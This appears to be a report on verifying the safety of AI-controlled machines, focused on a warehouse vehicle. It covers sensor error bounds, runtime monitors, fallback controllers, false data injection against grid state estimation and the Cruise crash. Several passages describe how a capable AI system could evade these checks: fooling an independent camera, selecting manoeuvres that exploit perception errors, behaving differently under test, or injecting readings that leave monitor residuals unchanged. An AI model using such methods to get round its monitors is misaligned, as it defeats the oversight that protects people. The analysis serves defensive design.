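Buying from a second maker helps least here, because both lasers follow the same physics. It still helps if the owner of a DNA synthesiser or a drone worries about a hidden backdoor, since an attacker would then have to get into two supply chains. But the two makers may buy the same chip or use the same open-source software, and the buyer may never find out.

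The weight calculation on flight 888T suggests a cheaper kind of physical diversity, deriving the same quantity from data collected for another purpose. The warehouse's stock records should show that an aisle contains a pallet, and the vehicle's log should show where it last put down a steel panel. Neither source depends on reflected light. Delivery records can be out of date, but they will rarely be wrong for the same reason as a laser.

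Voting can cancel the benefit of diversity. If the vehicle has two lasers and one sonar, the glass sheet produces readings of 6.0, 6.0 and 1.5 m, and a majority vote discards the sonar reading. The same mistake occurred on flight 888T, where two sensors with the same fault outvoted the one without it. The designer should at least treat the two lasers as one voter. If the vehicle can safely stop, it should use the shortest reading instead of voting.

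If the vehicle acts on the shortest reading, and the sonar gives a false short reading once in 1,000 measurements and takes ten a second, the vehicle will brake for nothing about every 100 seconds. Managers would soon want the gate to ignore the sonar unless a laser also gave a short reading, and the vehicle would again fail to detect glass. Requiring two short sonar readings in a row would reduce the false stops to about one a day if the errors were independent, but would delay braking by a tenth of a second.

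Separate control of the sensors matters most against a capable AI system. A sonar and a laser offer little protection if the system can steer both, install software on them or sign their readings. The ceiling camera would be far more useful if it ran on its own network, held its own signing key and had a fixed view that no command from the vehicle could change. The system would then have to mislead the camera by changing the scene, for instance by stacking a tall load in front of an obstacle. The gate could guard against this by treating any floor the camera cannot see as occupied.

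Maintenance is also a form of control, and sensors that share it can fail together. The two frozen sensors on flight 888T were on opposite sides of the fuselage, but the same rinse reached both. A warehouse could have different people service the laser and the ceiling camera on different days, so that one person's mistake, or wish to keep the vehicle moving, affects only one sensor.

With a separately controlled camera overhead and a sonar beside the laser, the vehicle would have to fool all three sensors at once, and it could do so only by driving and putting things down. There may be few ways to do this, though nobody can put a probability on the system finding one. A system that can also message the people who maintain the camera has more options, and adding sensors in the aisle would not remove those options.

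## Can the error of a perception system be bounded in advance?

The warehouse vehicle's gate needs a value for e, the maximum difference between a measured distance and the true one, however many sensors the vehicle carries. The examples so far have mostly assumed 10 cm. A rangefinder's maker can support such a figure with bench tests, but a camera's error depends on a neural network, the lighting and what is in view. Researchers have found several ways to estimate a limit for such systems before they go into service and to prove a controller safe as long as the limit holds.

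### What a margin costs in speed

Since a command must be safe at every true distance within e of the reading m, the highest permitted speed is the one whose stopping distance equals m − e. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 2 m/s², that speed in metres per second is

v = √(1 + 4(m − e)) − 1.

| Limit on the error, e | Permitted speed at a reading of 2.0 m | Permitted speed at a reading of 6.0 m |
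|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m/s | 4.00 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 1.93 m/s | 3.96 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.65 m/s | 3.80 m/s |
| 1.25 m | 1.00 m/s | 3.47 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 0 | 3.12 m/s |

At a reading of 2.0 m, an error limit of 2.0 m makes the guarantee useless. The proof is still valid, but the vehicle avoids the pallets only because it never moves. At a reading of 6.0 m, the same limit reduces the vehicle's speed by less than a quarter.

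Whether a guarantee is empty also depends on the vehicle's job. With e = 1.25 m, the vehicle comes to rest at a reading of 1.25 m, and the pallets may be anywhere from touching its bumper to 2.5 m away. That might be acceptable for a vehicle that only carries parcels along the aisles, but it is useless for one that has to pick up pallets.

A smaller e restores the speed. The hardware's arithmetic check works the same way whether e is 1 cm or 1 m, so the designer needs separate evidence that e is large enough.

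### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and his colleagues developed perception contracts to provide this kind of evidence for neural networks. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains the idea with a speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the needle at least 5 mph below the limit will never speed.

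A perception contract specifies which outputs the perception system may return in each true state. It has to meet two conditions.

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the actual output lies in the set.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever outputs in the set the perception system returns.

If both correctness and conformance hold, the vehicle is safe. Engineers can prove correctness, because it concerns only the controller and the physics. Conformance concerns a neural network and its surroundings, so they have to test it. But they no longer need to define what a road user looks like in pixels, which Seshia and colleagues thought impossible. A contract for lane keeping refers to metres from the centre of the lane, which testers can measure by other means.

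In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built such a contract for a simulated electric car. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each camera image, and other software then calculates the car's distance from the lane's centre and its angle to the lane. The car counts as unsafe if it is more than 2 m from the centre. The method has five steps.

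1. Divide the car's possible positions (within 1.2 m of the centre) and headings (within 15 degrees of the lane) into as many as 160 cells, and collect at least 300 simulated images for each cell.
2. Fit a linear formula in each cell for what the perception system reports on average, which allows for any steady bias.
3. Find the smallest deviation from that average that would make the car's steering error grow at the next moment. Smaller deviations are harmless, so this sets the permitted radius for the cell.
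4. Replace the perception system in the control code with a stand-in that may return any value within the radius, and use a program checker to confirm that the steering error never grows.
5. Run the real perception system on test images and count how often its output falls within the radius.

The radius comes from the safety requirement rather than the network's past errors, so the network's outputs can be tested against it. In several of the smallest cells, over 90% of the outputs passed. But the pass rate was very low in a band of cells where the car was centred or already steering back at the right angle. Steering error there is already close to zero, so almost any misreading increases it, and the permitted radius shrinks towards zero. Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because a car in the middle of its lane is in little danger. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't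 cover those cells, and a car that drives well spends most of its time in them.

According to the paper, a 90% pass rate does not mean a 90% probability of safety, because the test images were spread evenly over each cell and a real car's positions would not be.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, started from the data instead, then searched for the conditions in which the resulting contract was good enough. Their simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 km away and 120 m up. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and geometry converts these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The scene's brightness and the sun's angle vary between approaches.

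The algorithm samples positions and lighting, then fits a radius wide enough to contain a chosen share of the outputs. It computes every path the aircraft could take if perception returned any value within that radius. If some path leaves the approach corridor, the algorithm discards the lighting conditions with the worst errors, divides up the starting positions and repeats the process. After 12 rounds, every computed path stayed inside the corridor under the remaining lighting conditions.

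Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples. To be 99.9% confident that the true share of outputs inside the contract is no more than one percentage point below the measured share, the team needed

n = ln(1000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500.

They used about 40,000 samples and measured 92.4%, so the true share is probably at least 91.4%. Strictly, the inequality requires samples that weren't used to fit the contract, but the algorithm uses the same samples to fit the contract and to measure the share. With so many samples, this probably makes little difference.

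All 30 simulated landings in the approved lighting were safe, while 8 of 10 in the rejected lighting left the corridor. One rejected region had nearly normal brightness, but sun glare hid the points that the network needed. The team also simulated a drone flying through a series of gates in their laboratory. It was safe on all 20 flights in approved conditions and failed on 19 of 20 in the others.

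This is an impressive way to find where a camera cannot be trusted, but it is much weaker as a guarantee, because the safety theorem requires every output to lie inside the contract. During the 30 safe landings, about 410 of 30,000 outputs lay outside it, or roughly 14 per landing, so the theorem may not strictly apply to any of those landings. The evidence that they were safe is that they succeeded, and 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. An aircraft can usually survive a stray reading because the next good one corrects it, but the theorem does not account for this.

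Mitra calls the result a "statistical guarantee" that the network stays within its bounds. According to Quanta Magazine, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method in early 2024 for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's AI chief technologist, expected the uncertainty in the engineers' estimates to be one of the biggest challenges, since most errors involve something people wrongly believe they know.

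The newest version, from Miao, Darir and Mitra's *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), uses a contract in reverse. It computes all the states that could have produced a car's camera readings, and the car then acts on the riskiest one. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the uncorrected car had broken its safety rule, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the computed set, which a second neural network had learned from data, did not always contain the true state.

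The short time required is encouraging. The team chose scenarios in which the car had already gone wrong, so the 12 failures don't give a failure rate for ordinary driving. But they are a reason for concern about a system that seeks out such scenarios.

### A margin inside the controller

A proof-gated actuator can only accept or refuse a command, but a safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Engineers often build the filter around a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive or zero in every safe state. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

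For the vehicle, h could be the clear distance, with a rule that it may shrink by at most h metres per second. Ignoring reaction time and braking, the vehicle may then drive at 2 m/s when the pallets are 2.0 m away and at 1 m/s when they are 1.0 m away, so it never reaches them. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) extends this to uncertain measurements with a filter that subtracts a margin large enough to keep the rule true in every state within the error limit. With e = 0.5 m and a reading of 2.0 m, it would allow 1.5 m/s. On machines where a motor's effect depends on the state, the margin also grows with the strength of the command.

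They tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within a safe range. With an error limit of 0.2, the Segway left that range with an ordinary filter but not with the robust one. In a second test, software trained on 800 camera images estimated the Segway's position and tilt. The Segway stayed safe with the robust filter, but the software's largest error was 0.201, so the proof's assumption that errors stay within the limit was false.

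Dean and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of finding the limit. Research on machine learning mostly studies average error, they note, while a safety proof needs a limit at every point. They assume that the error in any state is at most

Lγ + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, L measures how fast the error can change from one state to the next, and σ reflects the noise in the training data. Suppose that for the warehouse camera Lγ is 5 cm and σ is 20 cm. With 100 training examples nearby, the limit is 7 cm, and with four it is 15 cm. With none, there is no limit at all, so a vehicle that drives into an unphotographed corner of the warehouse has left the proof behind.

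### Conformal prediction

Much of the recent work relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. It doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) applies it to a simulated vehicle that steers between round obstacles using noisy position readings.

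They ran the vehicle 500 times and recorded the largest error in each run. For a 95% guarantee, the method multiplies 501 (the number of runs plus one) by 0.95 and rounds up to 476. The 476th smallest recorded error, 0.0742, became the limit, compared with an obstacle radius of 2.0. The safety filter then treats every obstacle as larger by that amount, plus an allowance for growth in the error between measurements.

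If the next run is like the other 500, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 476th smallest of the 500 is therefore at least 476/501, or just over 95%.

"Just like the others" means that the runs must be exchangeable, so that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of results. Runs under the same controller in the same range of conditions are exchangeable. If somebody waxes the floor after run 500, the next run is not exchangeable with the earlier ones, and the 95% no longer applies.

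Jahanshahi and Chen prove that the vehicle's true position stays safe throughout a run with at least 95% probability, given exchangeability and their other assumptions. Their runs last five seconds, so an hour contains 720, and a 5% allowance would permit the error to exceed the limit in an average of 36 of them. To reduce the allowance to one run in a million, the warehouse would need at least 999,999 calibration runs, because the method gives no finite limit on the error with fewer. Those runs would take about 58 days of continuous driving, with another instrument recording the vehicle's true state throughout.

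The 95% is also an average over runs. Suppose the limit always holds in 95 of the warehouse's 100 aisles and never in the other five. Runs spread evenly over the aisles would satisfy the guarantee, but a vehicle that used only those five aisles would exceed the limit every time.

### When the controller changes

A tighter error limit lets the vehicle drive faster, and faster driving can change the errors. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore recalibrate until the limit stops changing. In their test, the commands happen to cancel out of the error equation, so the vehicle's behaviour has no effect on the errors. This simplifies the demonstration, but it leaves out the difficulty that matters most for guaranteed-safe AI, which is that a system's behaviour can change its perception errors.

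In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) address this difficulty for predictions of how people move. Their example is a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Records of such crossings are weak evidence of what the pedestrian will do if the car accelerates. Their planner calibrates a safety radius under its current plan. Before it switches to a new plan, it widens the radius by β times the largest change in any command, where β is an upper bound on how strongly people can react.

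Suppose calibration in the warehouse shows that workers stay within 0.8 m of their predicted paths, and β is 1.5 m for each m/s² of change in acceleration. A new plan whose acceleration differs by at most 0.2 m/s² needs a radius of 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 m. After driving under the new plan, the vehicle can recalibrate and may be able to shrink the radius.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues believe these are the first valid safety guarantees for such interactive settings. But the guarantees depend on β, which exists only if a small change in the vehicle's behaviour produces a small change in the worker's. People often make yes-or-no decisions. If a worker steps out when the vehicle seems slow enough and waits otherwise, a tiny change in speed can change the worker's position by a metre or more, which is more than a modest β can bound.

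*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the same repair to control barrier functions, with an assumed limit on how much changing the controller can change the errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends it to groups of machines, where updating the safety margins can invalidate the guarantee by changing how the machines move.

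*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes an approach that seems more promising for an opaque AI system. It starts from a controller that is known to be safe and limits how much more likely a new controller can make any behaviour. This also limits how much more often errors can happen, so nobody has to predict how they will change. With a cap of 3, an event that happened on one trip in 10,000 can happen on at most three in 10,000. In the earlier canteen aisle example, the system could use the aisle on at most 3% of trips instead of 1%, so the risk could triple but not rise a hundredfold.

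The cap is restrictive because it has to cover whole sequences of commands. If each command could be 0.1% more likely than under the known safe controller, a particular sequence of 36,000 commands, an hour's worth, could become about 4 × 10¹⁵ times more likely. With a cap of 3 over the hour, a system that spreads its changes evenly could make each command only about 0.003% more likely. A system held that close to the safe controller can do little that the safe controller didn't already do.

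### A system that looks for errors

The footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues gave a bound of (1 − p)ⁿ for n decisions, where p is the chance that the model is wrong at each one. If p is one in a million, the bound is about 96.5% for an hour of driving. A bound of 99.9% for the warehouse would require p to be about one in 36 million. Showing that by testing would take about 108 million decisions without an error, or 3,000 hours of driving. Even that figure assumes that successive decisions are independent tests, but two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

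Taking p from ordinary operation has a more basic problem. In the formula, p is the probability of an error at the step the system actually takes, given everything it has learned so far, but ordinary records give the average error rate over the steps that earlier vehicles took.

Suppose perception badly overstates the clear distance in one situation in a million. Before each command, the AI system compares 1,000 possible manoeuvres and picks the one it predicts will produce the longest reading. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 involves a bad overestimate is about 0.1%, and the system will tend to pick that manoeuvre. So p is now about one in 1,000, and the bound for an hour falls from 96.5% to practically zero. The sensor is no worse, and more records from ordinary driving would only give a more precise estimate of the one-in-a-million rate.

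The calculation assumes that the system can predict its own readings, errors included, which today's warehouse vehicles presumably cannot do. But the aircraft study shows how much an error rate can depend on where a machine goes. At randomly sampled positions, 7.6% of the outputs lay outside the contract, compared with 1.4% along the paths the aircraft flew. For the drone, the figures were 27.6% and 6.4%. Both rates were lower along the flown paths even though nobody had designed the autopilots to avoid errors. A system that gains from errors would raise the rate, as the robot arm trained on camera scores did.

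One remedy is to calibrate with the AI system in control, so that the records reflect its behavior. This works only while that behavior stays the same, so it fails if the system keeps learning, or if it can tell a test from normal work and acts differently. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that testing has trouble ruling out the second case. They also advise developers to assume that conditions will change after deployment, because powerful AI is likely to create new situations.

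Another approach is to divide the conditions into cells, as Hsieh and colleagues did, and use the error rate of the worst cell instead of the average. The bound then holds whichever cell the system enters, although the system's actions could still favor the most error-prone conditions within a cell. The amount of testing grows quickly with the number of cells. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 error-free trials per cell, or 480,000 for 160 cells. Dividing six conditions, such as brightness, dust and the angle of approach, into ten levels each makes a million cells, which require three billion trials.

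### Limits that hold in every situation

A worst-case limit avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how often anything happens. If a rangefinder's timing circuit can never be wrong by more than 0.67 nanoseconds, it adds at most 10 cm of error, even if the AI system searches for the worst moment to take a reading.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest judging sensor models by the strictest standard on their scale, which requires a safety property to hold in all possible worlds. Taken literally, this standard would make the guarantee empty, because in some possible world the rangefinder returns 6.0 m whatever is in front of it. A useful limit on error has to exclude some worlds, and physics can justify some of those exclusions.

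The most obvious physical limit on a laser rangefinder's error, the speed of light, rules out underestimates but not overestimates, which are the dangerous errors. An echo cannot return before light has had time to reach the nearest reflecting surface and come back, so, barring stray light and electronic faults, the rangefinder cannot report less than the distance to that surface. But a steel panel can deflect the pulse onto a longer path, and the speed of light does not limit how long that path can be.

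Measuring the vehicle's motion gives a better limit on the error. Suppose the vehicle has a trustworthy measurement of 6.0 m to a stack of pallets and has since driven 1.5 m towards it. The stack is now 4.5 m away, regardless of the rangefinder's current reading. If the wheel sensors measure the distance driven to within 2%, the calculation adds at most 3 cm of error. The AI system cannot make this limit false by choosing an unusual route, provided that the wheels grip and the stack does not move. However, the limit does not cover an obstacle that has appeared since the first measurement, or one that the first measurement missed.

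Nobody has a comparable limit for cameras. According to Hsieh and colleagues, tools that verify neural networks establish properties only in a small neighbourhood of a given input, and an image of a new scene may be far from every checked image. In 2023, Li, Yang and colleagues described the perception software in both of their studies as well beyond what such tools could handle. They treated it as a black box and sampled it, so the result again depends on who chooses the situations.

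Even the rangefinder's 10 cm error bound holds only for an opaque surface that sends the pulse straight back. With the sheet of glass 1.5 m ahead, the rangefinder reads 6.0 m, an error of 4.5 m, without any fault in the timing circuit. Setting e to 4.5 m would cover that sheet and limit the vehicle to 1.65 m/s, but the next sheet could be half a metre ahead. To cover glass anywhere in the aisle, e would have to be as large as the reading, which would reduce the permitted speed to zero.

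## Do conservative fallbacks work when the sensors are wrong?

Any vehicle that moves has to rely on an assumed limit on sensor error, and sooner or later the error will exceed that limit. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI want a runtime monitor to detect when the readings stop matching the world model and hand control to a fallback controller, which takes the machine to a safe state, usually a standstill for the warehouse vehicle.

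### What a monitor can catch

Suppose the rangefinder reads 6.0 m and the vehicle is driving at 2 m/s towards a stack of pallets. One cycle of monitoring goes like this.

1. The monitor predicts the next reading. After 0.1 s it should be 5.8 m.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the residual.
3. If the residual is within a threshold, say 15 cm, the AI system stays in control.
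4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over and brakes.

If the rangefinder freezes at 6.0 m, the residual at the next check is 20 cm, and the vehicle stops with plenty of room.

Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes how to derive a monitor from the safety proof. Their theorem prover turns a proved statement about a model into arithmetic conditions that a computer can check at every step. One condition tests whether the controller chose a command that the proof covers, and another tests whether the machine then moved as the model's equations predict. This method removes the risk that a programmer writing the monitor by hand would forget one of the proof's assumptions. Some of the derived monitors are stricter than necessary and raise false alarms.

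Such a monitor could detect the patch of spilt oil that reduces the vehicle's braking from 2 m/s² to 0.5 m/s². After a tenth of a second of braking, the vehicle should have slowed by 0.2 m/s but has slowed by only 0.05 m/s. An alarm is useful only if a safe plan still exists when it sounds, and here none does, because the fallback controller relies on the same brakes. A vehicle that started to stop 2.0 m from the pallets still hits them at about 1.7 m/s.

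Fulton and Platzer also apply their monitors to a system that learns by trial and error. While the model fits the observations, the system may choose only commands that the proof covers. When the model stops fitting, the restriction lifts, and the system earns a reward for bringing the observations back into line with the model. In experiments this quickly returned the system to familiar conditions, but Fulton and Platzer note that the safety guarantee lapses unless the model's error has a known limit. The design suits a simple learner that would otherwise be stuck, but it would be a poor choice for a capable AI system, which could lift the restriction by making its readings disagree with the model.

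### Keeping a way back

A simplex architecture pairs an untrusted advanced controller with a trusted baseline controller, and a decision module switches to the baseline before it is too late to recover. The usual version requires engineers to prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues remove that requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) by checking each backup plan while the machine is running. Ammann cites their design as a reason to think that guaranteed-safe AI can rely on proofs about only the next few moments.

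Suppose the warehouse vehicle is moving at 2 m/s, which takes 2.0 m to stop, and the clear distance is 2.3 m.

1. The advanced controller proposes to hold 2 m/s for the next 0.1 s.
2. The baseline controller extends this into a complete plan: hold 2 m/s for 0.1 s, then stop. The plan needs 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 m.
3. The decision module checks the plan against the model. Since 2.2 m is less than 2.3 m, it stores the plan, and the vehicle carries out the first command.
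4. The clear distance is now 2.1 m. The advanced controller again proposes to hold 2 m/s, which would need 2.2 m. The decision module rejects the new plan and carries out the rest of the stored one, so the vehicle stops 10 cm short of the pallets.

The stored plan also takes over if no new plan arrives or if checking one takes too long. Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, if the initial plan is safe and the decision module accepts only plans that stay safe forever. The induction works because a safe plan can be replaced only by another safe plan. In one simulation, 15 F-16 fighter aircraft had to cross a circle at the same time. Two of them collided when neural networks flew them without the decision module, but with it all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

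Ammann is right that the advanced controller only has to keep the machine recoverable for a step or two. But the stored plan must remain safe if the machine repeats its last command indefinitely, so long-term safety depends on the fallback. This is easy to establish for a parked vehicle and much harder for an aircraft.

This design's best feature for a machine with unreliable sensors is that the decision module checks each plan before the machine needs it. If the rangefinder stops working, the vehicle can still carry out the stored plan, which is based on a reading taken a moment earlier.

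The decision module can't handle a false reading at the time of the check, because it takes the state as given. It also assumes an accurate model, which Mehmood and colleagues don't consider too demanding because traditional control theory assumes one too. If the sensors missed the sheet of glass 1.5 m ahead, the module would accept the plan to hold 2 m/s and then stop, and both the command and its backup would lead to a collision with the glass.

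### Permission that expires

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. A shorter period is easier to verify, but the next proof has to be ready sooner. The warehouse gate already works this way if each certificate covers only a tenth of a second.

Certificate expiry is a good defence against components that stop responding. If the prover crashes or a tampered rangefinder erases its key, no new certificate arrives and the vehicle stops. But a plausible false reading renews the permission just as a true one does.

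Renewal is a better safeguard when it depends on evidence that the AI system does not control. The warehouse could let the vehicle's permission lapse every hour unless a technician has inspected the rangefinder and its bracket. A missed inspection would then stop the vehicle, whereas the vehicle would keep running if inspections were only scheduled on a staff rota.

### False data that fits the model

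Ammann considers electricity grids suitable for guaranteed-safe AI, and grid engineers have compared sensor readings with models since at least 1970. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) precisely describes false readings that this comparison cannot detect.

A control centre estimates the state of its grid, x, from meter readings, y. In a simplified linear model,

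y = Hx + noise,

where the matrix H depends on how the lines connect the grid and on their electrical properties. The usual estimate of the state is

x̂ = Ky, with K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW.

The matrix W gives more weight to more accurate meters. Multiplying K by H gives the identity matrix, so KHc = c for any c. The monitor computes the residual, y − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if the residual's length exceeds a threshold.

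Now suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

K(y + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂.

The attack shifts the estimate by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes, but leaves the residual unchanged. According to *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020), the chance of detecting such an attack is therefore no greater than the monitor's false-alarm rate.

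In a simple example, three stations, A, B and C, have a metered line between each pair. The state is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which measure how far the alternating voltage at B and at C, respectively, lags behind the voltage at A. In suitable units, the line from A to B carries x₁, the line from A to C carries x₂, and the line from B to C carries x₂ − x₁. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 5, accurate meters show 3, 5 and 2.

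| Readings | A to B | A to C | B to C | Do the first and third add up to the second? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| One meter altered | 4 | 5 | 2 | No, so the residual grows |
| Two meters altered together | 4 | 5 | 1 | Yes, so the residual stays at zero |

In the last row, c is (1, 0), and the control centre concludes that x₁ is 4.

The attacker must know H and have access to the right meters. Liu and colleagues regard both as serious obstacles for an outsider, because a grid's layout changes often, power companies normally keep information about it inside their control centres, and many meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is also inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the damage, and an experienced operator might notice something odd.

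The number of meters an attacker must control is a smaller obstacle. With m meters and n state variables, an attack always exists for someone who controls any m − n + 1 meters. In the example, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. An attacker often needs far fewer than m − n + 1, because each part of a grid affects only a few meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, inserting a chosen error into one state variable usually required controlling only 10.

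An AI system behind a proof gate would have an advantage over an outside attacker, because it must know H to write certificates against the world model. Even an outsider may be able to learn H from the readings, as a data-driven attack does. Access to the meters would be the remaining obstacle, but in the warehouse the system may not need to touch a meter. The angled steel panel would add the same 4.5 m to the readings of three identical lasers, so they would still agree.

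The remedy is to protect some measurements from the attacker. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that, to detect these attacks, it is necessary and sufficient to protect a set of "basic" measurements, meaning enough meters to determine the whole state by themselves. If the meters from A to B and from A to C are secure, the attacker cannot change x₁ or x₂ without altering a secure reading, so c must be zero. If only one of them is secure, an attacker could still alter the other two meters together. The paper also considers checking selected state variables independently.

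This requirement is demanding because unprotected meters can make the estimate more accurate but cannot make up for a gap in the protected set. In the warehouse, sensors outside the AI system's influence must be able to establish the clear distance without the vehicle's own sensors.

### Perception that predicts

Most perception software infers objects from images. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider this backwards and therefore prone to error. They recommend that a self-driving car use its model of the surroundings to predict what its sensors will report, then adjust the model to reduce its prediction errors. A fast, routine process handles small errors, while a slower one handles large errors, which they call surprises, by reasoning about the cause or trying another model.

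The proposal would make the model less sensitive to a single bad image, because the model retains information from earlier observations. If a worker walks behind a rack, the model should still include the worker, even if the aisle appears empty a moment later. The prediction errors also provide a continuous measure of how well the model fits.

But they measure only how well it fits the readings, so the sheet of glass would cause no surprise. Bloomfield and Rushby treat assured perception as a long-term challenge and suggest prediction as one possible route. They also point out that engineers can build a highly reliable guard to check a car's driving decisions, but that the guard relies on the same model of the surroundings as those decisions.

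*Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by Barak Or (2026), uses the term "silent failure" for cases where such checks pass but the system authorises an action that the true state makes unsafe, or for which it has too little evidence. In one example, a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 m to stop, including a 20 cm margin. A pallet is hidden from view, and the robot can be sure of only 0.8 m of clear space, but an out-of-date map shows the aisle as free. A filter for harmful instructions passes the order to fetch a pallet, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as correct.

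In this example, the robot's own data did not support 0.95 m of clear space, so a check on the data's age and coverage would have blocked the command. The part of the definition that refers to the true state is much harder to use, because no monitor can evaluate it while the machine is running. The review found no line of research that supplies a complete check between an AI model's proposal and the physical action, but it reports no experiment of its own on how well such a check would work.

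### The Cruise collision

A fallback controller also acts on an estimate of the state. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

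| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car was travelling at 18.6 mph. Its software classified the collision as a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her. |
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spun, because her body resisted the car's motion. |
| 5.8 | The software registered the wheel slip and began to slow the car. |
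| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. |

She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software could respond to a collision by pulling over out of traffic or by staying still, depending on features such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. It chose to pull over because it had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise later summarised Exponent's finding that a map error had contributed, since the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

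Pulling over was meant to be the safe response. The industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", although the term's standard definition guarantees only a stable stop. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, so the parts apparently worked as designed. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but never identified them as part of a person.

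The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before the impact, lost track of her after the Nissan hit her, and then identified her only intermittently. This is good evidence for Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, because a model built on the assumption that people don't vanish should flag a pedestrian's disappearance at the front bumper as an anomaly.

One monitor did help by detecting a mismatch between commanded and actual motion when the wheel spun. The software responded without knowing the cause. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Even so, the car took about four seconds from the start of the manoeuvre to begin slowing down.

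When the car first stopped, its readings were consistent with a person being underneath, so a gate that allowed only actions safe in every state consistent with those readings would have blocked the manoeuvre. Koopman similarly argues, from engineering practice, that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every nearby person, including anyone beneath it, and that waiting briefly for remote staff would have been justified. Those staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

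A car that waits in the road blocks traffic, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier stranded Cruise cars may have influenced the design. Cruise updated its software and said that the car would have stayed still with the update. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be a very slow way to find such a flaw or confirm the repair. To show with 95% confidence that such collisions happen less than once in 100 million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive about 300 million miles without one.

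The case is weak evidence of how often driverless cars hit people. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, closed its investigation after Cruise had ceased operations. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2025), counts five collisions with pedestrians among 1,113 reported conflicts.

### Machines that cannot stop

The warehouse vehicle has an unusually good fallback, because no false reading can make a parked vehicle with its brakes on hit the pallets.

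A drone has to find somewhere to land, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. Mehmood and colleagues suggest sending a group of aircraft into circles that do not intersect, to give people time to intervene. This counts as permanently safe in a model that leaves out fuel use, but a real aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low. The circles are also separate only if the position estimates are right. If each aircraft may be up to 200 m from its estimated position, the gap between two circles has to be 400 m wider.

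A stored plan loses its value much faster in the air. If a machine loses its position sensors and tracks its motion with an acceleration sensor that is wrong by 0.1 m/s², its position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.1 × t² metres. That is about 11 cm during the 1.5 seconds the warehouse vehicle takes to stop, 5 m after ten seconds and 180 m after a minute. The vehicle stops before the error matters, but an aircraft needs new readings to continue its plan.

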